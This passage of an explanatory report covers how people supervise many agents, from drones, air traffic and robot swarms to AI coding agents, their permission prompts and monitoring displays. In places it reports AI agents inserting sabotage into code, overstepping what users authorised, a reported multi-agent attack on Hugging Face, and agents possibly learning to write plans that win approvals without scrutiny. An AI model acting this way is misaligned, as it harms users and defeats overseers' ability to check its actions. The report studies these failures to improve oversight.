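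The formulas also assume that someone knows when neglect time has ended. A drone with a failed engine may report it, but an agent that has misunderstood its instructions can carry on without asking for help, so the supervisor has to inspect even agents that seem to be working well. If each agent in the original example also needs a half-minute inspection in every cycle, the fan-out falls from 10 to 9/1.5 + 1 = 7. Skipping the inspections would bring the fan-out back to 10 but leave these errors uncorrected.

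### Experiments with different numbers of vehicles

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, reviewed earlier experiments and found that the number of vehicles one person could supervise depended on which parts of the job the computer did. They divided the job into keeping the vehicle stable, navigating it, and managing its mission. In a study by Dixon and colleagues, one operator could handle the navigation and camera of one drone with suitable automated help, and perhaps of two if the automation was reliable.

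Cummings and Guerlain found that operators could control up to 12 Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. The missiles flew and navigated themselves, so the operators had to deal only with the mission. However, a missile can't circle indefinitely while its operator is busy. The result is therefore weak evidence that one person could supervise 12 drones that need help with their routes.

Giving more of the job to the computer can also make its mistakes easier to miss. In a study by Dunlap and colleagues, operators could accept, reject or replace plans that combat drones proposed. The proposals were usually right, and operators got into the habit of accepting them, so the drones attacked more things that were not targets. The researchers had tested groups of four, six and eight drones and chose four for their final design.

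In *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a NASA study by Monk, Rorie and colleagues, 15 working drone pilots each flew one, three and five simulated Reaper aircraft in separate 40-minute runs. The pilots sent the aircraft to circle over places of interest for a set time and kept them clear of other traffic. Each run included six planned conflicts, each of which triggered an alarm.

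| | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned conflicts in which aircraft came too close | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Missions completed per run | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |
| Extra time spent circling after the set time | 16 seconds | 76 seconds | 214 seconds |
| Time off course after avoiding traffic | 46 seconds | 60 seconds | 70 seconds |

Pilots with five aircraft kept them clear of traffic almost as well as pilots with one. They completed more missions in total than pilots with three, but fewer per aircraft (2.5 compared with 3.1). They also left aircraft circling for more than three minutes longer than necessary.

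The alarms probably explain much of this pattern. Pilots heard a sound when a conflict arose, but they had to watch a timer to know when a mission was over, and they heard nothing when they could send an aircraft back to its route. A supervisor with many agents may therefore respond well to problems that trigger an alarm but neglect others.

Pilots also had trouble with simultaneous alarms. The map showed warnings from one aircraft's point of view at a time, and pilots had to click to switch to another. When a conflict involved an aircraft they were not viewing, they took about 15 seconds to respond if it was the only conflict, and about 30 if a second had arisen at the same moment. Some did not notice the second conflict until it became more urgent and the alarm sounded again. Pilots said they could comfortably manage about three aircraft at most.

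### Sixty aircraft in one sector

Air traffic controllers can handle far more aircraft when a computer does most of the work. *Evaluation of High Density Air Traffic Operations with Automation for Separation Assurance*, by Prevot, Mercer and colleagues, describes another NASA simulation, run in 2010, in which 12 controllers, half of them recently retired, worked eight sectors in the central United States. One sector reached 62 aircraft, while today's rules cap these sectors at about 18 each.

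The computer looked for conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead and sent most of the solutions straight to the aircraft. It also handled routine jobs such as passing aircraft to the next sector. Controllers dealt with the conflicts it could not solve within set limits, steered aircraft around storms, and kept arrivals on schedule.

The controllers' workload depended more on these jobs than on the number of aircraft. Workload ratings were lowest when there were no storms, whatever the traffic, and some controllers described the quietest periods as "dull and boring". This fits with fan-out, because an aircraft that the computer manages adds hardly any work until something goes wrong.

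Safety was a different matter. The researchers had planned 1,450 losses of separation that would happen if nobody acted, and 42 occurred over 12 hours. That is a success rate of 97 percent, but it also means that two aircraft came too close about every 17 minutes somewhere in the eight sectors. (The researchers counted aircraft as too close below 5 nautical miles and 800 feet, slightly less than the usual vertical minimum.)

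Late or missing detection by the computer contributed to 64 percent of these losses, and controllers' mistakes to 12 percent. Most involved an aircraft that was climbing or descending, whose path is harder to predict. Losses were not noticeably more common when a sector was fuller. Controllers with 40 or 60 aircraft could hardly be expected to spot by eye the conflicts the computer missed, since 60 aircraft make 1,770 pairs. The simulation therefore shows that one person can handle the requests such a system sends, but not that they can catch the conflicts it misses.

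Controllers also did their remaining work less well in heavy traffic. When storms were growing, aircraft still spent 29 percent of the planned time inside them in lighter traffic and 49 percent in the heaviest traffic. This was partly because the forecast assumed storms would not change shape, but the forecast was equally poor at both traffic levels, so it does not explain the difference.

### One commander and 100 robots

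The largest number of agents comes from a research programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, conclude that one person can. In November 2021, two trained commanders took turns directing a swarm of small ground robots and drones in a mock town on an army base in Kentucky. The robots searched buildings for coded tags that stood for things such as hostile fighters, bombs and useful information.

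The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the town as a three-dimensional model. The commander chose a tactic, such as surveying the outside of a building, rather than driving robots. Software picked suitable robots nearby, and the robots planned their own routes. When a drone's battery ran low, another could automatically take its place. The team had also prepared and rehearsed plans in simulation, so a commander could start a whole phase of the mission at once. Oregon State University quotes Adams comparing the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments to it.

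The commander was therefore mostly supervising groups. One picture of the display shows six groups starting a mission. If each group needs one minute of attention in every ten, six groups keep the commander busy 60 percent of the time, whether each has 5 robots or 17. Adding robots to a group takes little extra attention as long as the robots handle their own problems. The commander is likely to reach a limit when a group breaks up because several robots fail in different ways.

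Adams and colleagues continuously estimated the commanders' workload from measurements of their mental effort, speech, hearing and movement, and from a model of visual load. Workload reached the overload range in 3.2 percent of 12,181 estimates. The commanders completed their missions, often in difficult conditions. But there were only two commanders, both from the team that had developed the system, and low workload doesn't show that they noticed every robot in trouble. The result is good evidence that a trained person can direct a large swarm through prepared tactics, but weak evidence about how well that person can watch 100 separate robots.

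### Answering requests or watching continuously

A staffing ratio means little without a description of the job. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) concluded from a single programme of research that one experienced operator could monitor the health and status of up to 15 drones but manage the missions and cameras of no more than three.

The same problem arises with vehicles on public roads. Suppose a robotaxi company has one remote worker for every 40 cars, and each car asks for help once every two hours, for 2 minutes. The requests take up 40 minutes of each hour, so the worker can just about keep up. If the worker also has to look for problems that the cars don't report, the remaining 20 minutes allow 30 seconds per car. At 5 seconds a look, the worker sees each car once every ten minutes, which is too seldom to prevent a crash.

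A ratio of 1 to 40 could therefore be reasonable for answering questions but meaningless for continuous watching. The ratio also depends on whether the company counts every car it owns or only those on the road, and every worker it employs or only those on duty. With three shifts a day, keeping one worker on duty for every 40 cars means having at least three on the payroll. The same questions apply to delivery drones, with the added difficulty that a drone can't pull over while it waits for an answer.

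### Which request should come first?

Agents that share one person's attention can also reduce that person's load by choosing carefully when to ask questions. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model this choice mathematically. Each agent lacks one piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager will accept. In each period, it can search old records for the answer or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. It can also send the person a question and keep working or searching while it waits. If it finds the answer before the person replies, it withdraws the question.

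The agent doesn't know whether the answer is in the records at all. Let *p* be the chance that it is, and *α* the chance that one search finds it if so. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

*q*(*k*) = *pα*(1 − *α*)*ᵏ* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)*ᵏ*).

With *p* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.5, the first search has a 30 percent chance of succeeding. If it fails, the second has a 21 percent chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14 percent chance. Each failure makes it more likely that only the person knows the answer, so at some point the agent should stop searching.

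When an agent should ask a person for help depends on its other work as well as its own uncertainty. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because it can keep working while it waits for the answer. Agents with more work they can do alone may therefore ask the person more questions, even though they seem to need less help.

Which question a person should answer first depends on what other questions are waiting. Suppose each answer takes a minute. Agent A can do nothing until it gets its answer, and each minute of delay costs $3. Agent B has two more minutes of other work, and each minute of delay after that costs $7. The person should answer A first, because B's answer will still arrive in time. Now add agent C, which is in the same position as B. If the person still answers A first, either B or C gets its answer a minute late, which costs $7. If the person answers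 A last, A waits two minutes longer, which costs $6. The person should now answer B before A, even though neither agent's situation has changed.

Ranking agents by separate scores can't account for how their tasks delay each other, and Wang and colleagues prove that no such ranking is always optimal. Their method calculates this delay for each pair of tasks and adds up the costs. In 864 artificial cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07 percent of the best possible. Its average cost was also 18 to 31 percent lower than those of three common rules for deciding when to ask. It again had the lowest average cost in a smaller test in which AI agents carried out purchasing tasks.

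The person in the model is much simpler than a real supervisor. They are available at random, answer at most one question per period, and never slow down or make a mistake, however many questions are waiting. Switching between tasks takes them no extra time. The agents also know what information they lack and recognise the right answer when they find it. In practice, an agent may settle on a wrong answer from old records and never ask, which would shorten the queue of questions but add errors for the supervisor to find.

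Some companies already adjust how readily their agents ask people for help. Wang and colleagues give the example of OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company whose customer-service agents follow rules for passing problems to staff. The company can change the thresholds for passing on a problem when it is short of people. This keeps the queue manageable, but the agents then handle more doubtful cases alone when the fewest people are free to check them.

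## What helps people who run several AI software agents at once?

A developer who runs several AI coding agents has to keep them from interfering with each other and respond when they get stuck. In one small experiment, developers finished more work with less effort when a tool planned the tasks and showed which agents needed attention, but they did not feel more in control. Coding agents also ask for permission before running commands. People approve nearly all of these requests, and in one test they approved most of the dangerous ones too.

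### Working with three agents

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers at Microsoft, half of them PhD interns. On average, the developers estimated doing 45 percent of their coding with several agents at once, 49 percent with a single agent and 6 percent without AI. They typically started another agent to fill the time while they waited for the first. They usually ran three, but one developer had run eight side by side, and another had sent small, separate jobs to 20 agents in the cloud.

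All 14 people said that coordinating and watching the agents took real effort. One person concentrated on one window and then couldn't remember, or even find, what they had told the agent in another. Seven kept notes in text files, which they could reread or give to the next agent. Ten arranged their screens to see every agent at a glance, although small windows made details easy to miss.

People running several agents stepped in when one finished, asked a question, hit an error or took much longer than expected. Questions and errors needed the quickest response, but people missed these signals most often.

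Nobody can read everything several agents write. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produce 34 to 47 tokens a second (a token is about three-quarters of a word), while an adult reads about 5. Three agents writing at the slower rate would produce text about 19 times as fast as a developer could read it.

### Conflicts without a map

Coding agents have no positions on a map, so nothing on the screen shows two of them getting closer to a conflict. The developer has to know what each agent is going to change and what it assumes.

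In the earlier support-ticket example, the page-number and export jobs both change a file called tickets.py. The imaginary developer has never worked on that file and is surprised that the jobs overlap, since their descriptions don't mention it.

Two other jobs in the example have to be done in order. One agent changes a data-import program so that it retries after a failure, and another writes tests for this feature. The tests have to check how many times the program tries and what it does if every try fails, so the first agent has to settle both points before the second starts.

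If the developer knows which files each task involves, a simple rule covers both cases. Let *W* be the set of files a task will change and *R* the set of files it relies on. As far as files are concerned, tasks A and B can safely run at the same time if

*W*(A) ∩ *W*(B), *W*(A) ∩ *R*(B) and *R*(A) ∩ *W*(B) are all empty,

where ∩ picks out the files that two sets have in common. The page-number and export tasks fail because both change tickets.py. The retry feature and its tests fail because the tests rely on code that the other agent is changing. In practice the sets are partly guesses, since an agent chooses many of its files as it works.

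The rule doesn't prevent incompatible decisions. Suppose one agent decides the import program should skip any record it can't read, while another builds a monthly report assuming every record was imported. The agents use different files and each one's tests pass, but the report's totals are wrong. Version-control software wouldn't flag the conflict, because it compares only lines of text. To prevent this, someone has to decide how to treat unreadable records and tell both agents.

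An air traffic controller has a few minutes to act when two aircraft are in conflict. A conflict between coding agents may do no harm until the developer combines their work, but it takes more work to fix the longer both agents build on it. Eleven of the 14 people interviewed therefore divided the work so that agents would not touch each other's output. Some gave each agent its own copy of the code, which stops agents from overwriting each other but leaves the developer to resolve any conflicts when combining the copies. One person simply fixed overlaps afterwards, but another found that this took longer than doing the jobs one at a time.

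### A plan, logs and status cards

Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot, a tool based on these habits that runs alongside the developer's usual coding software. The developer pastes in descriptions of the jobs, known as tickets, and an AI model compares them with the code and suggests which jobs can run at the same time.

The example has five tickets, which make ten pairs. Two pairs need care because one contains two tickets that change tickets.py and the other contains the retry feature and its tests. The tool's plan runs three tickets at once and then the other two. If each ticket took ten minutes, one agent would need 50 minutes and three agents would need 20. A fourth agent would not save time, because both remaining tickets must wait for earlier ones. The order of the work can therefore limit the useful number of agents before the developer's fan-out does.

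While an agent works, the tool keeps three versions of the record: everything the agent did, a shorter account of its decisions and progress, and a one-line summary. A developer returning to a task can read the summary first and open the longer versions if needed.

A dashboard shows each task as a card in one of three columns, for finished, current and future work. The card is blue while the agent is running, and it lists the files the agent has touched. If the agent asks a question, hits an error or goes quiet for too long, the card turns yellow, blinks and shows a line explaining why. When the agent reports that it has finished, the card turns green and prompts the developer to check the result before moving it to the finished column.

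Text and blinking back up the colours, so a developer who can't distinguish them can still use the cards. Green could mislead people because on FAA displays it means normal or safe, while here it means only that the agent has reported finishing. The cards show developers which agents have stopped, but an agent that has misunderstood its task stays blue as long as it keeps working, so developers can't tell from the card that it has gone wrong.

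### Testing the tool on 16 developers

To test ParallelPilot, Long and colleagues recruited 16 people from Microsoft's research and engineering staff. All had run several agents before, but 15 described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at it. Each person worked on one project with the tool and another without it, and the researchers varied the order and which project was done with the tool. Without the tool, people used GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, and could still open several sessions, make separate copies of the code and keep notes.

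The two projects were a dating app and a shopping app. Each had six tickets, of which two changed the same file, two depended on each other and two were independent. People had 20 minutes for each project.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| People who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Time on task | 16.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
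| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Felt that their interventions redirected the agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |

(The last four rows are average ratings from 1 to 7.)

The tool raised the rate of completed tickets by 63 percent, and people ran about one more agent at their busiest. They also found switching between agents less disruptive. Fourteen of the 16 preferred the tool to their current way of working. The gain in tickets may be an underestimate, because people who finished all six tickets had nothing more to do.

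The small increases in feeling in control and in redirecting agents could easily be due to chance. The experiment had only 16 people, so it could have missed a modest improvement, but any effect was much smaller than the one on noticing. People also did not become reliably more willing to trust the agents' output or leave the agents unwatched.

A likely explanation is that the tool helped people notice a problem but not judge it. A yellow card shows that an agent is stuck, but to get it moving again, the developer has to understand what it has tried and why. Some people felt they understood this less well with the tool, because checking each window by hand had kept the details fresh in their minds. One described "giving up my internal representation" of the work. Air traffic controllers also seem to understand the traffic less well when they only watch it.

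### What the experiment leaves open

The researchers tested the plan, logs and dashboard together, so nobody knows how much the coloured cards contributed. The blinking may have mattered more than the colour. In the simulated radar experiment described earlier, students noticed a flashing green triangle about twice as fast as a steady red one.

The plan may have done more than the dashboard to increase output. People whose ratings of planning and coordination improved most tended to complete more extra tickets (a correlation of 0.55). Those whose ratings of monitoring improved most felt more efficient but did not reliably complete more. These correlations come from 16 people and can't show what caused the improvement.

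The plan may also have taught people a habit they could use without the tool. Six of the eight who used ParallelPilot first said they later applied what they had learned when working without it, for example by asking Copilot which tickets shared files. This would have reduced the tool's measured advantage. It also suggests that developers can get part of the benefit by asking that question before starting any agents.

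Researchers could test what the colours do by comparing the full tool with a version that has plain grey cards. Keelawat, Wohn and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *ARGUSCALE*, using a display for instructors who follow several student discussions at once. The full display marked moments such as hesitant speech on each group's timeline. The 20 instructors and teaching assistants in the study found relevant moments faster and more accurately with this display than with a version that lacked the marks. Watching students talk is a different job from supervising software, but the same comparison would work for agents.

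An extra colour code may add little when the software already shows each agent's state. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026), a developer, describes marking each agent's window green if its work was ready for his decision, yellow if it needed his input and red if it was stuck. He later dropped the marks because they duplicated his software's display, so his account doesn't show that status marks are useless. His colours also differ from those in ParallelPilot, which uses yellow for both stuck agents and questions, so a developer who switches between tools could easily misread them.

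The experiment probably overstates how much the tool would speed up work that includes code review, because the developers did not have to review the code. At the measured rates, a ticket took about 3.7 minutes without the tool and 2.2 with it. If each ticket also needed 5 minutes of review, the totals would be 8.7 and 7.2 minutes, and the gain in speed would fall from 63 percent to about 20 percent. The tool did not clearly make review easier. When asked which way of working made the agents' output easier to check, nine people saw no difference, four chose the tool and three chose working without it.

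Even developers find it hard to review an agent's work. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94 percent missed sabotage that an agent had put into their code. When the software displayed an explicit warning, 56 percent still accepted the malicious code.

The tasks were also short. In a 20-minute session, people can remember most of what they asked their agents to do, so the logs may help more over a full day. But people with more practice running several agents may already plan around shared files and gain less from the tool.

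### Asking for permission

Agents also interrupt people to ask for permission, usually before running a command or changing a file. A bad command may delete data or send a password to somebody else without leaving a trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code afterwards can't replace checking commands before they run.

The largest set of figures comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in the result. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company was replacing most permission requests in its coding agent, Claude Code, with an automatic check. Users had been approving 97 percent of the requests, but they rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for approval.

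If 3 percent of requests were for something unwanted, users who read every request would still approve 97 percent of them, so that approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. A plan also gives people more to disagree with than a single command does.

An experiment that Anthropic commissioned provides stronger evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) rejected the command. The automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after they had seen 50 or more requests.

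This seems to combine two problems described earlier, the decline in detection during a long watch and the tendency to miss rare targets. But the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so developers protecting their own files might do better. Testers who clicked through quickly may also have seen more requests, which could explain part of the decline. The test didn't compare people with different numbers of agents, but if fatigue depends on the number of requests, someone running three agents would reach the fiftieth request in about a third of the time it would take someone running one.

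Many people avoid permission requests. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that the way users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, including a few of the same reports, the request did not make clear what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Because the paper covers only reports of trouble, it can't show how often approvals fail.

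Developers who review code carefully don't always give the same care to an agent's requests for approval. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did so more often than those who didn't. The survey can't show why, but knowing about a danger was evidently not enough to make people read each request.

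### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the number of requests is only part of the problem, because "oversight degrades the overseer". People have to judge a fast stream of actions while doing their own work, and they stop paying close attention after approving many routine actions. They also get less practice at the work the agent now does, and gradually lose the skill needed to recognise a mistake.

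Companies could then make matters worse by treating approvals as a sign of good work. Suppose a tired user approves plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, but questions plans that describe risks. If the company trains its next agent to get more approvals, the agent will learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim. Users will have even less reason to look closely, so their approvals will be even weaker evidence of good work.

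The evidence for these steps is uneven. Anthropic's test supports the claim that attention falls during a session. The evidence for lasting loss of skill comes mainly from other kinds of automation, studies of AI chatbots and people's own accounts, although the comments from ParallelPilot users are consistent with it. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility and don't show it happening in a working agent.

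They doubt that people will adapt to agents the way people adapted to search engines, because a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people are supposed to authorise while a longer plan is under way. They also doubt that people can adapt quickly enough, because agents keep changing.

There is some sign that users adapt with experience, though. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users more often let the agent act without asking, but also interrupted it more often. These users may have stopped checking every step and started watching for signs of trouble. That could be a better use of their attention, or they could be interrupting too late. To tell which, researchers would need to know how many harmful actions users stopped and how many they missed.

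Mitchell and colleagues want agents to ask for approval only before actions with serious consequences, and to present routine work for review in batches. They also suggest giving people breaks and regular practice without an agent, and planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them, like the test conflicts discussed earlier. Reviewing in batches gives people more context, but it comes too late to prevent a deletion, so it suits actions the developer can undo.

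### The case for approvals

An approval request can stop an irreversible action before it happens. It also lets users compare the action with what they meant, which only they know. For example, an agent asked to "clean up old branches" may delete shared copies of the code when the user meant only their own. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the company's automatic check missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorized by the user. Anthropic concedes that replacing careful manual approval with the check is "arguably a regression", and still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

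Letting users write rules in advance may not be safer than asking them to approve each action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. User-written rules blocked fewer unauthorised actions than either individual approvals or automatic review. Even so, when the agent asked for approval, people approved most of the unauthorised actions. The paper also describes an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 people preferred to confirm an agent's work at points during a task instead of only at the end.

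Approvals would probably work better if there were fewer of them. Suppose a developer runs three agents that each make 30 approval requests an hour. At 5 seconds each, the 90 requests take seven and a half minutes, but 5 seconds is too short to read a script. If only 9 of the 90 could do lasting harm, the developer could review just those and spend 50 seconds on each in the same total time. This would require a filter to pick out the 9, and nobody would review any dangerous request that the filter missed.

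Better filtering might also make people more useful as a second check. In Anthropic's test, human reviewers caught only 6 dangerous commands that the automatic check missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. But those reviewers also had to handle routine requests. Reviewers might catch more if they saw only doubtful cases, with an explanation of what each action would do.

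The content of each approval request also matters. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most requests in commercial products show only the raw command. Asking people to approve a whole plan gives them more information, and the high rejection rate for plans suggests that people do consider them. However, a plan only describes what the agent intends to do, so the software still has to block any action outside it.

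Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. They recommend that each request for approval show whether the user can undo the action. They also suggest separate ways to reject a single command and to reject the whole approach, since an agent that receives only a "no" may try to do the same thing another way. They warn against software that learns from repeated approvals what to allow in future, because a user who approves the same command fifty times may be doing so out of tiredness.

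Some developers already decide case by case how closely to supervise their agents. Anthropic's promotional article *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who runs three or four agents at once without approving each action. He goes back to checking everything himself when an agent reviews code on his behalf for other teams.

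## What should the display show when there are too many agents to watch?

A developer with four coding agents can go back to checking each one, but nobody can check thousands, so a display for a very large fleet has to leave most of them out. It can show groups, only the agents that depart from a plan, or a short list of cases that software has ranked as most urgent. In one experiment, people who saw only groups understood a swarm of drones better than people who saw every drone. But each method hides certain problems, which can include conflicts between agents.

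### How large the fleets are

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers how much of the company's research AI does and how well the company oversees its agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a news report on these measurements, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Looking at each one for a second would take more than eight hours, and there are about 450 million possible pairs of agents.

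People can struggle to read what a much smaller group of agents has done, even after the event. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Reading them at ten seconds each would take more than 194 hours, so one person reading day and night could not have kept up.

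Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of what each agent did and how it reasoned. They had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

### Showing groups instead of individuals

*Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people need to see individual agents. Each participant supervised four groups of 200 simulated drones over a city. Each group had to find a new base, much as a swarm of bees chooses a nest. Drones explored possible sites, judged their value and recruited other drones to the ones they favoured. Once 30 percent of a group favoured the same site, the group could commit to it.

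The participant had to steer each group of drones to the most valuable site within 500 metres, twice in a row. They could send more drones to investigate a site, tell a group to abandon a site, or order the group to move once enough drones agreed.

One display showed all 800 drones on the map, coloured by what they were doing. The other replaced the individual drones with a box for each group. The box had four quarters, for drones that were exploring, favouring a site, committed to a site or moving to it. Each quarter grew brighter as more drones entered that state.

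The analysis covered 28 people with each display. During the task, the researchers asked them questions such as which groups were investigating site 3 and whether support for site 1 would fall. People with the group display answered more accurately. The reported Mann-Whitney *U* was 702 out of a possible 784 (28 × 28), which means that a randomly chosen person with the group display would outscore a randomly chosen person with the other display about 90 percent of the time, counting a tie as half.

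Better awareness did not clearly lead to better choices. Site values ranged from 67 to 100. The chosen sites averaged 92.05 with the group display and 90.29 with the individual one, a difference that could be due to chance. The median was 95 with both, so there was little room for improvement. The drones could also decide without help, which probably limited how much the participant's understanding mattered.

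The comparison has a serious weakness, because participants used the individual display at Oregon State and the group display at Vanderbilt. The Oregon State participants were less aware of what the groups were doing, even though they scored slightly higher on a test of spatial reasoning and rated themselves better at video games. Those two differences don't explain the result, but other differences between the people or the sessions might.

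The questions also suited the group display because they were about what the groups were doing, which a person can answer without knowing where any single drone is. The result might have been different if people had needed to find a failed drone. If 5 of a group's 200 drones stop working, the brightness of a quarter changes by at most 2.5 percent of its full range, which nobody is likely to notice.

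A group display can hide a conflict between groups. The participants had to stop two groups from moving to the same site. Grouping the drones meant there were only 6 pairs of groups to consider, compared with 319,600 pairs of drones. But each site's symbol showed the support of only the group that favoured it most, so participants had to look elsewhere on the display to find out whether a second group also favoured it.

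Earlier experiments reviewed by Roundtree and colleagues don't all favour group displays. People did worse with them when steering a swarm around obstacles to a place, but did as well or better when judging a swarm's structure or working over a connection of varying quality. A plausible reason is that someone steering around an obstacle needs to know where the swarm's edge is, which a symbol for the whole group may not show.

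How a display groups agents matters as much as whether it groups them. Suppose a display for 500 software agents shows that 94 percent are working normally. The other 30 might be working on 30 unrelated jobs, or they might all be changing the same payment system. If the display groups agents by the system they affect, a problem with the payment system stands out. If it groups them by the employee who started them, the 30 may be spread across so many groups that every group looks healthy.

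### Showing only departures from the plan

When a team of agents shares a plan, software can compare the agents' reports with the plan and show only the differences. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2003) describes two such systems, one for army units with hundreds of soldiers, robots and vehicles spread over a wide area, and one for a handful of ground and air robots.

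The plan lists each member's tasks, the required order of some of them, and the expected results. It also shows which tasks depend on each other, so the software can detect when one member's delay will hold up another. Whether a delay matters therefore depends on the plan.

Wilkins and colleagues sort possible alerts into eight types because each type usually needs a different detection method and response. The examples below are invented.

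| What the software detects | Example with warehouse robots |
|---|---|
| A breach of the plan | A robot is six minutes late for a handover |
| A breach of a general rule | A robot enters an aisle where people are working |
| A new opportunity | A cancelled order leaves a robot free to help elsewhere |
| Hostile activity | Someone keeps blocking the robots on purpose |
| A breach, opportunity or threat that lies ahead | A battery will run out before the last delivery |
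| A reason to switch to a backup plan | The lift has failed, but the ramp is open |
| A fault in the system | Position reports have stopped arriving |
| An event that somebody asked to hear about | The last urgent order has left |

If the software reported every one of these events, people would soon ignore it. Wilkins and colleagues therefore have it estimate the value of an alert to the person who would receive it, and show only those worth the interruption. A simple way to express the idea, though not their own formula, is

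value = chance that the alert helps × benefit if it does − cost of the interruption.

Suppose three robots are waiting for a fourth that is six minutes late. An alert has a 50 percent chance of saving 20 minutes of work and takes 2 minutes of the supervisor's time. Its value is 0.5 × 20 − 2 = 8 minutes, so the software shows it. If nothing depends on the late robot, the chance of helping might be only 5 percent. The value is then 0.05 × 20 − 2 = −1 minute, and the software doesn't show the alert. If the supervisor is dealing with an emergency and would lose 12 minutes to an interruption, even the first alert should wait, because its value falls to 0.5 × 20 − 12 = −2 minutes.

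The software also has to avoid repeating alerts. If a robot is already six minutes late, a crude monitor would send another alert for each additional minute of delay. A second alert is useful only if the extra delay changes what the supervisor should do.

Experts in the two fields judged fewer than 10 percent of the alerts to be unwanted. This is low compared with the rates of unnecessary alerts in air traffic control, although the studies define "unwanted" differently. Departures from a plan are probably also much more common than conflicts between aircraft, so a smaller share of the alerts would be false even if the software were no more accurate.

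The 10 percent also covers only one kind of error, unwelcome alerts. It leaves out problems that the software missed or wrongly decided weren't worth mentioning, because those produce no alert for an expert to judge.

This method also cannot reveal a mistake in the plan. In the earlier data-import example, both agents could follow their instructions exactly and still produce a wrong report, because they made different assumptions about unreadable records. If the plan is bad, an agent that departs from it may be doing the right thing.

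Software agents often have no detailed plan to depart from. If an agent's only instruction is to repair the page numbering, almost anything it does to the code could count as part of the job. Listing every step in advance would make departures easy to detect, but the agent would then set off an alert whenever it found a better way. A possible compromise is to list only the files the agent may change. The agent could then choose its own method, but would still set off an alert if it changed files that belong to another agent's task.

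### Comparing agents with each other

Some problems are easier to see if the display shows agents' states relative to each other. Suppose two robots are carrying a beam, and the plan lets each drift up to 10 centimetres from its path. If both drift 8 centimetres to the left, the beam is safe. If each drifts 8 centimetres away from the other, the gap between them grows by 16 centimetres and the beam may fall. Both robots are within their limits in either case, so a display of each robot's drift would show nothing wrong, but a display of the gap would show the problem immediately.

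A relative display, by contrast, can miss an error that both robots share. If both drift 2 metres to the left, the gap between them stays the same while they carry the beam into a wall. The supervisor needs to see both the gap and the distance from the plan. With many robots, the display also has to select which gaps to show. A hundred robots form 4,950 possible pairs, but if they carry beams in teams of two, only 50 of those gaps matter for the beams. Collisions between robots from different teams would need a separate check.

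The same comparison could work for software. If two agents are supposed to use the latest version of a shared file, a display that compared their versions would show when one was out of date, even though each agent may look fine on its own card.

### When the agents' reports are wrong

This kind of plan-based monitoring relies on agents to report their own state. Wilkins and colleagues could accept that because their vehicles and soldiers could carry positioning devices, whose readings don't depend on what anyone says happened. An AI agent's statement that it has finished a task is less reliable than such a reading.

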